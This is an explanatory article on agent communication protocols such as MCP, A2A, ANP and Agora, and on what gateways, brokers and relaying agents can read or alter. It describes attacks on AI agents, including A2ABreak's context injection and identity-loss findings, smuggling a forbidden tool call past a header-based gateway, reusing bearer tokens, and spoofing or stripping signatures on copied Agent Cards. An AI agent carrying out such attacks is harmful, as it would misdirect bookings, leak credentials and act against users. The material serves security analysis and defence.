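# Agent-to-agent communication protocols and what they assume about intermediaries

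## How agents exchange messages, and who stands in between

An agent communication protocol is a set of rules by which AI agents find one another, hand over tasks and return results, even when different organisations run them. An *agent* here is a program that runs on a language model and takes actions, such as calling tools or sending tasks to other programs. In *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication*, Kong, Lin and colleagues (2025) use the example of a holiday to show how agents differ from chatbots. A chatbot can write a travel plan, while an agent can check the weather, buy the tickets and book the hotel. Companies increasingly build each agent for one narrow job, so arranging a holiday may require several agents that share a common message format.

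The two best-known protocols are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025 and later gave to the Linux Foundation. Both are now widely used. In July 2026 the MCP project counted nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software libraries (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A2A reached its first stable version in March 2026, and more than 150 organisations back it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). Huawei, for example, uses A2A to connect its phone assistant to the agents inside apps.

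Both protocols describe an exchange between two parties, a client that sends requests and a server that responds. In practice, a message often passes through intermediaries, such as a company's gateway, a message store, or a second agent that forwards part of the job to a third. The last agent then has to decide whether to spend someone's money or delete someone's files based on a message handled by several intermediaries it doesn't know.

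### What agents send each other

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) covers the link between an agent and its tools. The host, which is the application the user runs, keeps the whole conversation and controls what each tool provider sees. It starts a separate client for each provider, and each client talks to exactly one server, the program that offers the tools. A request can be very short. One in the July 2026 announcement contains an operation (call a tool), a tool (search), an argument (otters) and a few lines about the calling software.

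A2A covers communication between agents, which the A2A project distinguishes from tools. A tool takes structured input and behaves predictably, whereas an agent plans, remembers earlier turns and may ask questions. In the project's example of a car repair shop, a customer reports a rattling noise to the shop's manager agent over A2A, and the manager agent asks for a video. The mechanic agent then uses MCP to read error codes from a diagnostic scanner and A2A to ask a supplier's agent about a spare part.

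*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, reduces A2A to four objects. The Agent Card is a document in JSON, a common text format for structured data, in which an agent states its name, skills, address and login requirements. The task is the unit of work, with an identifier and a state such as "working" or "completed". Messages carry the back-and-forth about the task, and an artifact holds what the task produced.

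Under the A2A specification, every message has an identifier, a role and one or more parts, and each part holds text, the bytes of a file, a link or structured data. Optional fields tie the message to a task or conversation and hold free-form metadata. The role field has only two working values, one for messages from client to server and one for the reverse, and neither identifies the person behind the request. A message with the role "user" may therefore come from a person's own assistant or from an agent five steps removed from any person. Messages also have no field for digital signatures, although Agent Cards do.

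A caller sends its credential alongside the message rather than in it. In a sample request from the Agentic AI Foundation for a driving route without tolls, the body contains the request text and a header contains the caller's credential.

A2A treats the remote agent as opaque by design. The caller gets a card, a task identifier and the states the task goes through but, as Ghumare points out, not the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. Businesses can therefore let their agents cooperate without exposing the agents' internals, but the caller cannot tell from the protocol whether the remote agent does the work itself or passes it on.

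### Encryption, signatures, TLS and access tokens

Encryption turns a message into a form that only the holder of the right key can read. It does not by itself establish who wrote the message.

To create a digital signature, the signer computes a short value from the message and a private key, then attaches it to the message. Anyone with the matching public key, which the signer publishes, can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this message. If somebody changes one character, the check fails. A signature does not hide the message's contents, and it stays valid if somebody sends the same message again, so signed messages usually also carry a date or a serial number.

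TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind "https" web addresses, protects a connection between a client and a server. The server presents a certificate, in which an authority the client already trusts vouches that a public key belongs to a particular domain name. The two sides agree on fresh keys, encrypt everything they exchange and detect any change in transit. Usually only the server proves its identity; when the client presents a certificate too, engineers call it mutual TLS. TLS protects a message only until it reaches the other end of the connection. Whoever controls that end can read the message in plain text, and if they forward it, nothing in the message shows that TLS once protected it.

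An *access token* is data that gives its holder specified permissions at a service, such as permission to make bookings. A login server typically issues the token, and the caller attaches it to each request. The common kind, the bearer token, works for anyone who has a copy, so an intermediary that can read a request containing one can make its own requests until the token expires. The token also isn't tied to the content of the request. If an intermediary changes "one ticket" to "ten tickets" in the body, the token in the header is still valid.

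### The kinds of intermediary

An *intermediary* is any party that handles a message between its originator and the party that acts on it. A *hop* is one direct connection between two neighbours on the message's path. Some protocol documents define intermediaries more narrowly. A draft of the Model Context Protocol transport rules uses the word for load balancers, gateways and monitoring tools, a category that would not naturally include a language-model agent in the middle of the path. For the final recipient, it makes sense to count all of these as intermediaries and sort them by what they can do to a message.

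Of these intermediaries, a load balancer, which spreads requests over several copies of a server, can do the least. In its simplest form, it forwards encrypted data it cannot read. It can still detect who connects to whom, when, and roughly how much they exchange, and it can delay or drop traffic. The 2026 revision of MCP made this forwarding easier. Previously, a server gave each client a session number, and the load balancer had to keep sending that client to the same copy. Now any copy can take any request.

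A *gateway* receives requests for the agents behind it, applies rules (who may call, how often, with which tools) and forwards them. It must read the requests to apply these rules, so the caller's TLS connection ends at the gateway, which opens a second connection to the agent. The new Model Context Protocol (MCP) rules have clients copy the names of the operation and the tool into headers, so that a gateway can sort requests without processing the body. This saves computing time, but the gateway can still read the whole request, because TLS encrypts headers and body together. According to the project's notes on the release candidate (Model Context Protocol, 2026), servers reject a request whose headers and body disagree. This catches mistakes and clumsy tampering, but a gateway can still change both so that they match.

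A2A callers may not know they are dealing with a gateway. When several agents share one address, the Agent Card gives the caller a routing string to repeat in every request, and the server defines what the string means.

A *model router* sits between an agent and the providers of the language models it uses. The agent sends its model the user's request, the conversation so far and the results of its tools, and gets back text that determines its next action. The router can read all of this. By changing the model's reply, it may well change what the agent does without altering any messages between agents.

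A *broker* is a server that stores and distributes messages among agents that do not connect to one another directly. Like a gateway, a broker can read and alter a message unless the sender has encrypted the message itself. Because it also stores messages, it can hold one back, deliver it twice, or deliver two in the wrong order.

A registry is a directory where agents look up other agents' cards. It fits the definition of an intermediary only loosely, since the task message never passes through it. It still belongs on the list because the card it returns determines where the message goes, and encryption doesn't help a caller who has encrypted the message for the wrong agent.

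Of the possible intermediaries, another agent has the most freedom to change a message, because it has to read the task, work out what the sender wants and write a new message for the next recipient. Rewording a request may be part of an agent's job, whereas a gateway that does so is malfunctioning or misbehaving. A check for changed bytes therefore can't distinguish an agent's good rewrite from a bad one.

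### One trip, three messages

Suppose Ana wants to go to Lisbon and asks her assistant, agent A, to book a flight and a hotel from 12 to 15 May for no more than €600 in total. A does not deal with airlines, so it passes the task to agent B, which compares offers from travel companies. (B is a commercial broker, not a message broker of the kind described above.) B chooses an offer and passes the booking to agent C, which belongs to a travel company and sits behind that company's gateway, G.

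```
Ana --m1--> A --m2--> B --m3--> (G) --> C
```

Ana is the *principal*, the person for whom all the others act. Agents A, B and C form the *delegation chain*. C's *immediate caller* is the party at the other end of C's connection, which is not Ana.

Leave the gateway out for the moment, so that there are three hops and three messages, m1, m2 and m3. Let TLS protect each hop. Then the following holds for each of them:

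mᵢ as received = mᵢ as sent (i = 1, 2, 3)

This is *hop-by-hop protection*, and it protects messages from anyone who only taps the line. But Ana needs m3 to agree with m1, meaning that what B orders from C is within what she asked for. The hop guarantees ensure this only if m2 also agrees with m1 and m3 agrees with m2. Both conditions depend on what happened inside A and B, where the messages were unprotected and the agents wrote new ones. If B writes €900 into m3, TLS will deliver that figure to C unchanged.

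C can establish little more than that its neighbour sent m3. Even that requires a client certificate or an access token, because C is the server on that hop and ordinary TLS does not prove the client's identity. With the gateway back in place, the last hop becomes two, C's neighbour is G, and C has only the information about B that G passes on. C cannot check m3 against Ana's €600 ceiling because it never received m1.

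*End-to-end protection* secures the message itself, so the receiver can check it no matter how many intermediaries it passed through or whether the receiver trusts them. Suppose Ana's phone signs m1 with a signature σ, and A and B send the signed original along with their own messages. C then receives m3 together with m1 and σ, checks σ against Ana's public key, and sees €600 in her request but €900 in B's order.

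That helps, but the signature proves only that m1 is Ana's. If she asked for "somewhere quiet near the old town", a person or program at C's end must still judge whether the hotel in m3 qualifies. Encrypting the request end to end would cause a problem earlier, because if only C could read m1, B couldn't use it to shop around.

Agent languages supported forwarding long before language models. KQML, developed in a US defence research programme in the early 1990s, had a message type for passing on another message. The KQML reference page *Networking performatives* lists one pair of fields for the origin and final destination and another for the two neighbours on the current hop, a distinction that A2A's role field does not make. A second page, *Facilitation performatives*, describes how an agent can ask a go-between to recruit a suitable third agent, which then replies directly to the original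 sender. KQML's successor, FIPA-ACL, had an act called "proxy" for much the same purpose. A go-between could use KQML's address fields to report where a message came from, but the fields did not prevent it from giving a false name.

### The end-to-end argument

The classic account of why protection on every hop does not add up to protection of the whole is forty years old. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, asked which jobs a network should do for the programs that use it and which jobs those programs have to do for themselves. Their main example is a program that copies a file from one computer's disk to another's. The reasoning goes like this:

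1. The application sets the standard of success. Here it is that the file on the second disk matches the original on the first.
2. Some failures happen where the network has no say. Saltzer and colleagues list five threats: the first disk returns wrong data, software makes a mistake while copying, a processor or memory chip glitches, the network loses or damages packets, or one of the computers crashes halfway. A perfect network would remove only the fourth.
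3. The application therefore needs a check of its own that spans the whole path. The second computer reads the finished copy back from its disk, computes a checksum (a short number that changes if the data change) and returns it for comparison with the checksum of the original. If the two differ, the program starts again.
4. That check also catches whatever the network got wrong.

A guarantee inside the network therefore cannot replace the application's check, and once that check is in place, the guarantee does not make the result any more correct. It can, however, make retries less frequent.

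The argument depends mainly on the second premise, which the paper supports with an example from M.I.T. Several local networks there were joined by gateways, and each gateway verified a checksum on every packet it received from the previous one. Programmers knew about the checksums and assumed the network was reliable. But nothing protected the data while they were in a gateway's memory, and one gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million. Source files of an operating system passed through that gateway repeatedly, and some were corrupted even though every hop had passed its check. The owners had to repair them by hand from old printed listings. Agent B, with Ana's request in its memory, is in the same position as that gateway, except that B is supposed to change what it receives.

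Saltzer and colleagues apply the same reasoning to several other functions, and three of these arguments fit the trip almost unchanged. They object that a network that handles encryption for its users must be trusted with the keys, that the data are unencrypted once they reach the target machine, and that the application still has to check whether the message is authentic. They also point out that a network can confirm delivery, but the sender wants to know whether the other side acted. When G accepts B's order, for example, Ana does not yet have a hotel room. Finally, a network can suppress duplicates it has made itself, but it cannot recognise a request that the application sends again as a new message after waiting too long for a reply. If B hears nothing for a minute and places the order again this way, only a component that can interpret bookings can tell that Ana does not want two rooms.

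The end-to-end argument leaves room for checks in the middle of a network when they improve speed. Suppose a network loses one packet in a hundred and a program checks a file only after the whole transfer. A file of n packets arrives whole with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37% for 100 packets and about 0.004% for 1,000, so the program would resend a long file thousands of times. Some checking along the way makes sense there. The argument also leaves room for controls that serve someone other than the two ends. Saltzer and colleagues accept encryption by the network as a safeguard against a program that deliberately sends out information it should not. A company gateway that stops agents from leaking customer records has a similar purpose, and the agents could hardly do that job themselves, since they are the ones under suspicion.

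The file example differs from agent communication in two ways. First, it considers only accidental errors. A checksum will expose a swapped byte, but a gateway that altered the file on purpose could alter the returned checksum too. To detect that, the ends need a signature or some other check based on a secret the gateway does not hold. Second, a file transfer has an exact test of success, which is whether the copy matches the original. Ana's request has no such test. A designer can use the end-to-end argument to decide where the check must go, but not to decide what "m3 agrees with m1" should mean.

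Identifying the ends also takes some care. Saltzer and colleagues compare a live telephone call with a recorded voice message. On the call, the network should pass on slightly damaged sound at once, because a delay is worse and the listener can ask the speaker to repeat. For the recording, a short delay does no harm and accuracy matters more, because the speaker will be gone when somebody plays it. The same data therefore need different designs. In Ana's trip, an engineer looking at a single A2A exchange will take B and C as the ends, and a check between those two covers m3 completely. For Ana, the ends are herself and the system that makes the booking, and B is another intermediary.

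## What the main protocols assume about intermediaries

Four questions help identify what a protocol assumes about gateways, brokers and agents such as B. Who proves their identity, and to whom? Between which two points are messages encrypted? What can a party in the middle read or change? Which protections may a developer leave out?

Protocol documents state requirements in a fixed vocabulary, which the internet standard RFC 2119 defines. A developer who ignores a MUST has not implemented the protocol correctly. A SHOULD is a recommendation that developers may set aside for a good reason, and a MAY leaves the choice to them. An agent that receives a task from a stranger can therefore count only on the MUSTs, and only if the stranger's software follows the protocol.

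### A2A 1.0: agents as ordinary web applications

Version 1.0 of the A2A specification treats an agent as an ordinary business web application. Companies already have login systems, certificates and encrypted connections for such applications, and A2A reuses them instead of adding its own. Section 7 leaves identity to the transport layer, the connection that carries A2A's messages, so the messages themselves have no field for the person behind a request.

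The client reads the Agent Card to see which login methods the agent accepts, such as an API key (a fixed password for programs) or a token from a login server. It then gets a credential, a step that A2A's 2025 text left outside the protocol, and attaches it to every request. The server MUST check each request against the login requirements it has declared. On Ana's trip, C would check B's credential, or the gateway's if the gateway substitutes its own.

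Encryption is mandatory in production, but checking the server's certificate against trusted authorities is only recommended (SHOULD). A client that skips this check has an encrypted connection to a server it has not identified. Common web libraries check certificates unless a developer turns this off, so the weak wording probably causes little trouble in practice.

The security rules in section 7 of the A2A specification don't define a separate role for gateways, so a gateway counts as the server the client connects to. Signing an Agent Card is optional, and the signature covers the card but not the tasks.

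Gateways use the Agent Card's routing string, which the specification calls the tenant. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, an article from the gateway company API7, points out that anyone can copy this string. A gateway that serves several customers at one address must therefore check that the caller's credential belongs to the customer named in the string. Otherwise, one customer could reach another's agents.

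The specification considers a whole chain of agents in one situation, when an agent pauses a task because it needs authorisation, such as a person's approval before it deletes something. If the agent's client is also an agent, that client can pause its own task and pass the request back, until it reaches somebody who can decide. The specification acknowledges that credentials sent back through the chain inside messages are visible to every agent on the way, and it recommends a separate secure channel. But it does not define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how anyone revokes it, as AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) notes. AGNTCY, a Linux Foundation project, has an interest in pointing out this gap because it builds identity software to fill it, but section 7.6 of the specification does lack these rules.

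Developers who want more protection can add an *extension*, a named set of extra fields. If a client requests an extension that the agent does not support, the agent SHOULD ignore it and carry on, unless the agent's card marks the extension as required. So A could attach a signed copy of Ana's request, but it could not count on anyone checking the signature.

### A2ABreak: attacks that break no rule

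*A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of these assumptions so far. It examines what harm an attacker could do in A2A 1.0 without violating the specification. Such a *compliant adversary* has valid credentials, sends only correct messages and may act as a client, a server or an agent in the middle. Testing a program against the specification would not reveal this harm, because every correct program inherits the specification's gaps.

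In the study, compliance means that all parties, including the attacker, obey every MUST and SHOULD and turn on every optional safeguard, such as signed Agent Cards. A successful attack therefore cannot be blamed on a victim's failure to turn on more protection.

The method has three stages:

1. Language models turned the specification into structured statements. One pass collected definitions of data and states, and a second, independent pass collected sentences containing words such as MUST and SHOULD. After merging the two sets and checking them against the source, the researchers had 929 statements.
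2. Only 283 of the statements described a state or a change of state; most of the others concerned the fields of a data object. From these 283 the models built a *finite-state machine*, a map of every condition an exchange can be in and every event that moves it to another. They mapped six phases separately, from discovery to the end of a task, then joined the maps and removed duplicates. The final machine has 37 states and 76 transitions.
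3. A model searched the machine for paths that violate a security goal the specification itself sets. A further step tried to refute each candidate by asking whether every move was possible, whether any rule forbade it, and whether the missing safeguard was really missing. Three of the researchers then reviewed the survivors by hand.

Five runs produced 17 distinct candidates, and the automatic check passed 16. Human reviewers accepted 11, rejected 4 because an existing rule would have stopped the attack, and marked 1 as a duplicate. Excluding the duplicate, precision was 11 out of 15, or 73.3%. The human review clearly mattered, since the automatic check had passed the 4 candidates that reviewers rejected.

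Of the eleven findings, two concern discovery, one concerns the start of a conversation, four concern task execution, and four concern pauses during a task. They include false claims about an agent's skills, updates that are still sent to a client that has lost its access rights, agents that wait for one another in a circle, and the loss of the original requester's identity over several hops.

Ana's trip illustrates the finding about the start of a conversation. A2A lets an agent group related tasks under a context identifier, so that B can use what A told it earlier. The specification ties each task to the client that created it, but it has no such rule for contexts. If another client of B learns the identifier of A's conversation, it can start a new task under that identifier, and B will draw on Ana's earlier requests when it answers. Whatever the intruder writes also becomes part of the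 history that B uses the next time it answers A.

The attacker needs a valid identifier, and the specification's examples use long random strings that nobody could guess. But a gateway or broker that carries A's messages can read the identifier in each one. If its operator also has an account with B, the operator has everything needed for the attack.

For this finding and two others, Lotfi and colleagues also built models in Alloy and TLA+, tools that search a formal description of a system for violations of a stated property. Each model produced a violation even with A2A's existing protections, but not after the researchers added their proposed safeguard. They reported the two problems they considered most severe, context injection and identity loss, to A2A's maintainers at the Linux Foundation. The project's Technical Steering Committee has replied and is working with them on changes to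 the specification.

The study examined a text and attacked no running systems, so it does not show how many deployed agents are vulnerable. Operators may already have closed some of these gaps.

It is also hard to tell how many problems the method missed. Lotfi and colleagues report an F1 score of 84.6%, which combines precision with recall, the share of real problems that a method finds. With a precision of 73.3%, that score requires a recall of 100%. The reviewers evidently judged only the candidates the tool proposed, without comparing them with an independent list of A2A's flaws. There is also no reference map of A2A's states and transitions. For 14 older protocols that have one, the method recovered 104 of 108 states but only 210 of 297 transitions. If it also missed transitions in A2A, it may have missed attacks that use them.

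The comparison with a simpler method also deserves some caution. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the specification, it proposed nine attacks in two runs, and all nine failed the framework's own check.

### The case for leaving identity to each deployment

A2A's designers had good reasons to leave so much open. Companies already use different login systems, and a new identity scheme for agents would need years of scrutiny before it deserved as much trust. Decisions about permission also depend on facts that only the receiving organisation knows, so Section 7.5 leaves them to each server. It mentions the requested skill, the attempted action, local data policies and the permissions in a token as possible factors.

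Lotfi and colleagues treat some of this openness as a defect. Their method counts a missing safeguard as a flaw unless the protocol clearly chose to exclude it, and a vague reference to implementers is not enough. A reader who sees section 7.5 as a deliberate division of labour could reasonably reject several of the eleven findings.

B's operator can close some gaps alone, for example by ruling that only the client who opened a conversation may add to it, or that a paused task expires after a day. Establishing identity over several hops is harder, because C cannot check who started a request unless A and B pass that information on in a form C understands. Companies that have never dealt with one another need a shared standard for that. For this reason, Lotfi and colleagues want the protocol itself to include a signed record of delegation. The argument for local control therefore seems strong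 for deciding what to allow, but weak for the evidence a server uses to decide.

### MCP after the stateless revision

MCP covers gateways in more detail than A2A does, largely because of its July 2026 revision. Before that revision, a client and server exchanged their versions and capabilities in an opening handshake. Now every request carries this information, along with the name of the client program. The program supplies this name itself and can enter any name.

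The rule that headers must match the body stops clients from getting forbidden requests past a gateway that relies on the headers. Suppose a company's gateway uses the headers to allow calls to a search tool and block calls to a deletion tool. A dishonest client could write "search" in the header and "delete" in the body. The gateway would let the request through, and without a further check the server would delete the files. Under the Model Context Protocol transport rules, any server that processes the body MUST reject such a request. Older versions of the protocol lacked this rule, so a gateway that applies policy from headers SHOULD reject requests that use those versions.

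A server can also have clients copy individual arguments, such as the region in which a database query should run, into headers. An intermediate server that does not recognise one of these headers MUST forward it. All these rules protect an honest gateway from a dishonest client, but they do not protect against a dishonest gateway.

The revision also moved information out of the server and into the messages that intermediaries carry. Sometimes a tool needs an answer from the user halfway through, such as confirmation that it should delete three files. Previously, the server held a connection open while it waited. According to the Model Context Protocol release notes, the server now sends back its question with a record of its progress. The client then repeats the original request with the answer and that record attached, so any copy of the server can take over.

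The record in the notes' example is ordinary text encoded in Base64, which anyone can decode. It contains a step number and a list of three files. A gateway could replace a file in that list after the user has agreed to the deletion, so a server that acts on the record should sign it or compare it with its own information. The same caution applies to the identifiers that the project recommends in place of sessions, such as a shopping basket number, which the language model passes back as an argument. Unless the server checks who owns the basket, anyone who sees the number may be able to use it.

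Some MCP features depend on intermediaries following the rules. According to the changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026), a server must now mark certain responses, such as its list of tools, as "public" or "private", which determines whether shared intermediaries may store them for reuse. If a gateway ignores a "private" mark, neither the client nor the server will necessarily notice. The revision also standardizes the names of tracing fields, which engineers can use to follow a request from the user's application through an MCP server to whatever that server calls next. These fields are the closest thing in the revision to a record of the request's path, but they exist for debugging, and any party that handles the request can rewrite them.

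The transport rules only recommend authentication (SHOULD), and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) lets developers leave out access tokens entirely. If a server does support them, the client MUST send a token with every HTTP request, and the server MUST check that the login server issued the token for it. A stolen token therefore doesn't work at other servers. A gateway on the path can still use it at the intended server, because this check doesn't cover who presents the token.

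Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) explicitly requires HTTPS for the login server's addresses and for the addresses to which it returns users after login, unless those are on the user's own machine. For other connections, implementers MUST follow the communication rules of OAuth 2.1, the general standard for access tokens on which MCP builds. Under the same document, an MCP server can also be an intermediary, because it often calls another company's service to do its work, and such a server is forbidden to pass on the client's token.

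### ANP and Agora

In A2A and MCP, a server identifies its caller by the credential sent with the request. The Agent Network Protocol (ANP), an open-source project for agents that meet on the open internet, gives each agent a lasting identity using *decentralised identifiers*, a World Wide Web Consortium standard. Each identifier leads to a document containing the agent's public keys, so a receiver can check a signature without a login server that both sides trust. ANP's version, did:wba, keeps the document on a website. Whoever controls the website can replace the keys, so the scheme still depends on ordinary domain names and certificates.

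*AgentConnect*, the reference software for Agent Network Protocol (ANP), combines these identities with signatures on web requests, so a receiver can tell which agent signed a request even if a gateway delivered it. ANP also distinguishes authorisation given by a human from authorisation an agent gives by itself, which neither A2A's role field nor a plain access token does. On Ana's trip, this would help C only if the request included Ana's authorisation, because B's signature identifies only B.

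Agent Network Protocol (ANP) treats end-to-end encryption as separate from proof of a request's origin. In April 2026, Chang (2026), a developer in the ANP community, described a design for direct messages, group messages and file transfers that only the communicating agents can read. The design was still being implemented. Agent Network Protocol's *anp*, a Rust version of the software, lists login, proof of a request's origin and group encryption as separate features. An agent can therefore sign a request that every gateway on the path can read. ANP has the means for end-to-end encryption, but a message sent over ANP is not necessarily encrypted that way.

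Agora is meant to let agents communicate efficiently without fixing a single message format in advance. Two agents can begin in ordinary language and then agree on a written *protocol document* for exchanges they expect to repeat. Other agents can find and use the document even if they have never communicated with its creators. Agora works on top of whatever connection the agents use and relies on that connection for login and encryption.

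An intermediary can exploit the document itself. If B persuades C to use a document in which "price" means the price before tax, B can change the meaning of later orders without altering the orders themselves. An identifier calculated from the document's text can reveal changes to the text, but not whether both sides chose that document for good reasons.

In February 2026, Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues compared MCP, A2A, Agora and ANP in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*. They identified twelve protocol-level risks and estimated the likelihood and impact of each during setup, operation and updates. They note that Agora's design assumes a cooperative environment and defines no attacker. They found plenty of specifications for ANP, but no rigorous security assessment and no experiments with hostile participants.

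Their estimates rest mostly on documents and earlier research, which makes them better suited to finding weak spots than to ranking the four protocols. The exception is an experiment on MCP that measured how often a client connected to several servers ran a tool from the wrong provider under different rules for resolving tool names. They trace that error, which can happen even when every connection is perfectly encrypted, to the lack of a mandatory check that ties a tool to its provider.

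### Protocols that run through a broker

A2A permits *custom bindings*, which carry its messages over something other than the standard web connections. Developers have used these to send A2A messages through brokers, often with MQTT, a protocol originally designed for sensors and other small devices.

In MQTT, a sender publishes a message under a topic, and the broker delivers it to everyone subscribed to that topic. To send C a booking request, B publishes it under C's topic with two properties: the topic on which B expects the reply, and data that links the reply to the request. The MQTT 5.0 standard requires the broker to forward both properties unchanged, but C has no way to check that it did.

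MQTT's acknowledgements confirm only that the broker has taken charge of a message. When B receives one, C may still be offline or may have refused the booking. Saltzer and colleagues' point about confirming delivery applies almost literally here.

A2A's rule that a server MUST authenticate every request still applies over MQTT, but it is harder to meet than over a direct connection because an MQTT message has no standard field for the publisher's login. C can meet the rule in only two ways. It can trust the broker to let only approved agents publish under C's topic, in which case the broker's access rules replace C's own login check. Or it can check an access token that B puts in the message, which the broker can also read.

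MQTT's security chapter is advisory, so the standard does not require TLS or login. A2A's encryption rule still applies in production, but TLS between each agent and the broker satisfies it. Even if B and C encrypt the message body, the broker can still read the topic and the other properties, which it uses for delivery.

Solace Agent Mesh, a framework from the messaging company Solace, sends A2A requests through Solace's broker, with the task in the message body and the routing and login data in the message properties. This suits a company that runs the broker and all the agents. The broker can deliver replies without reading the body, and agents can learn which user a task belongs to. If another organisation runs the broker, it can see who is asking whom for what kind of work, and may be able to reuse the login data.

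AGNTCY's SLIM (Secure Low-Latency Interactive Messaging) assumes less about the machines that relay messages. These nodes forward messages by agent name, and the agents can encrypt the content so that the nodes cannot read it. The nodes still need the names, so they can see which agents communicate with each other, and they can delay or drop messages. SLIM also treats each communicating agent as an endpoint, so it does not protect Ana's request from changes by B.

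### The protocols compared

In this table, "middle" means a gateway or broker that ends the encrypted connection, except in SLIM, where it means a forwarding node.

| Protocol | Who proves identity to whom | Where encryption holds | What the middle can read or change | Mandatory or optional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2A 1.0 | The server to its client by certificate; the client to the server by credential | On each connection | Everything, including credentials | Encryption in production and checking declared credentials: MUST. Checking the server's certificate: SHOULD. Card signatures: MAY |
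| MCP (July 2026) | The client to the server by access token, if the server uses them | On each connection | Everything, including tokens and records of progress | Matching headers and body: MUST. Authentication: SHOULD. Token system: optional, with strict rules once adopted |
| ANP | The signing agent to anyone who can fetch its public key | On each connection; between the agents if they use encrypted messaging | Signed but unencrypted content is readable; changes to the signed parts are detectable | Signing and message encryption are separate features of the software |
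| Agora | Left to the underlying connection | Left to the underlying connection | Depends on that connection | No security rules for hostile participants |
| A2A over MQTT | Usually each agent to the broker | Between each agent and the broker | Everything, unless the agents encrypt the body; topics and properties even then | TLS and login: optional in MQTT. Encryption in production: MUST in A2A |
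| Solace Agent Mesh | Each agent to the broker; user login data travel with the message | Between each agent and the broker | Task, routing data and login data | Depends on how the operator configures the broker |
| SLIM | Each agent to the network and to the other members of its session | Between the communicating agents, if they switch it on | Agents' names and the timing of messages; can delay or drop them | Encryption between agents: a setting for each session |

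## Finding the right agent and directing replies

TLS can prove to agent B that it has reached a particular domain, but not that it was the right domain to contact. For routing, agents assume that the address a sender holds leads to the agent it meant to reach. Suppose that B wants to book the hotel for Ana's trip through agent C, which belongs to an invented company, Tagus Travel, at tagus.example. B has never dealt with C before.

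### From a domain name to the first message

B first needs C's Agent Card. Under the A2A specification, B can fetch the card from a fixed path on the company's domain, ask a registry, or use a card that its operator configured in advance. If B starts from the domain, it goes through six steps, and somebody could send it to the wrong place at any of them.

1. B learns the name tagus.example from its operator, a web page or another agent. Whoever supplies the name can supply a lookalike such as tagus-travel.example, and every later check will then succeed for the wrong company.
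2. B looks up the name in the domain name system (DNS), which returns a network address. Somebody who falsifies the answer can bring B to another server, but that server will fail the certificate check if B performs one.
3. B requests the file `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. Whoever controls the web server, or a gateway or cache in front of it, can return a different card. A2A recommends that clients keep copies of cards to save traffic, so B may go on using a false card after the company has repaired its server.
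4. B reads the card's list of interfaces and takes the first one it supports. In production the interface's URL must use HTTPS, but it need not be on the domain that served the card. Companies that rent space from a cloud provider need this freedom. It also means that whoever wrote the card chooses where B goes next.
5. B reads how to log in and obtains a credential. Because the card can name the login server, a false card can send B to a server that collects its secrets.
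6. B sends the first message to the URL. If several agents share that URL, a gateway decides which of them receives it.

After login, an agent may offer an extended card with more detail, which replaces the public card for the rest of the session. B would have to check this second card as carefully as the first.

According to *Card Signing*, a documentation page for the agent-building framework AG2, an attacker who substitutes a card can point calls at another host, remove a login requirement, or advertise abilities the real agent lacks.

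### How an Agent Card signature works

A2A's defence against altered cards is an optional signature. A signature covers exact bytes, but two programs can write the same JSON with different spacing or field order. The signer and verifier must therefore first convert the card to the same string.

The internet standard RFC 8785 defines this *canonical* form. It sorts the fields of every object by name, removes spaces and line breaks between them, and gives numbers and text one standard spelling. Lists keep their order, so the signature also protects the order of the interfaces. A shortened version of C's card would look like this:

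```
{"name":"Tagus Booking Agent","supportedInterfaces":[{"protocolBinding":"HTTP+JSON","protocolVersion":"1.0","url":"https://agents.tagus.example/a2a"}]}
```

A2A adds two rules. The signer leaves out the card's `signatures` field, since a signature cannot cover itself. The signer also leaves out fields that repeat a default value, unless the field is required or someone set it explicitly. An empty list of extensions is left out, for example, but an empty description stays because every card must have one. The specification's step-by-step instructions shorten the second rule to removing properties with default values. A developer who follows them literally will drop the empty description, compute a different string and reject a validly signed card.

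The signature itself follows RFC 7515, JSON Web Signature. It comes with a small header, which in the specification's sample card decodes to this:

```
{"alg":"ES256","typ":"JOSE","kid":"key-1","jku":"https://example.com/agent/jwks.json"}
```

Here `alg` names the signing method and `typ` the type of object. The key identifier, `kid`, says which key the signer used. The optional key address, `jku`, is a web address where a verifier can download the signer's public keys. The signer encodes the header and the canonical card in Base64url, a way of writing any data in plain characters, joins them with a dot and signs the result:

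signed text = Base64url(header) + "." + Base64url(canonical card)

Because the signed text includes the header, nobody can change the key address and keep the signature valid.

To verify a card, the client takes a signature from it and finds the public key, either through `kid` and `jku` or in a store of keys it already trusts. It then rebuilds the canonical string from the card and uses the key to check the signature against that string. It must not use expired or revoked keys. A client that verifies cards must follow these steps, but verification itself is only recommended. In AG2's framework, developers must turn on signing and verification separately, so a company may sign cards that no client checks.

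### A copied card with a new address

Suppose an attacker copies C's card and changes only the URL, to `https://agents.tagus-travel.example/a2a`, which is on a domain the attacker owns. Ghumare, drawing on work by the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls this *shadowing*. The copy then reaches B, perhaps through a registry.

If the card is unsigned, B gets no warning that anything is wrong. The attacker's server presents a valid certificate for tagus-travel.example, so B sends it Ana's booking and a credential. If the credential is a bearer token that C accepts, the attacker can forward the request to the real C and pass back its answers. Ana still gets her room, but the attacker has a copy of every message between B and C and can change any of them.

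Suppose Tagus Travel signed the original. If the attacker changes the URL but keeps the signature, B computes a canonical string containing the new URL, so the signature check fails. But the attacker can also remove the signature.

| What the attacker serves | B ignores signatures | B downloads the key from the card's key address | B requires a signature from a key it already trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
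| Changed URL, company's signature | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Changed URL, no signature | Accepts | Accepts, unless it refuses unsigned cards | Rejects |
| Changed URL, attacker's signature and key address | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| An old card the company really signed | Accepts | Accepts while the key is still published | Accepts while it trusts the key |

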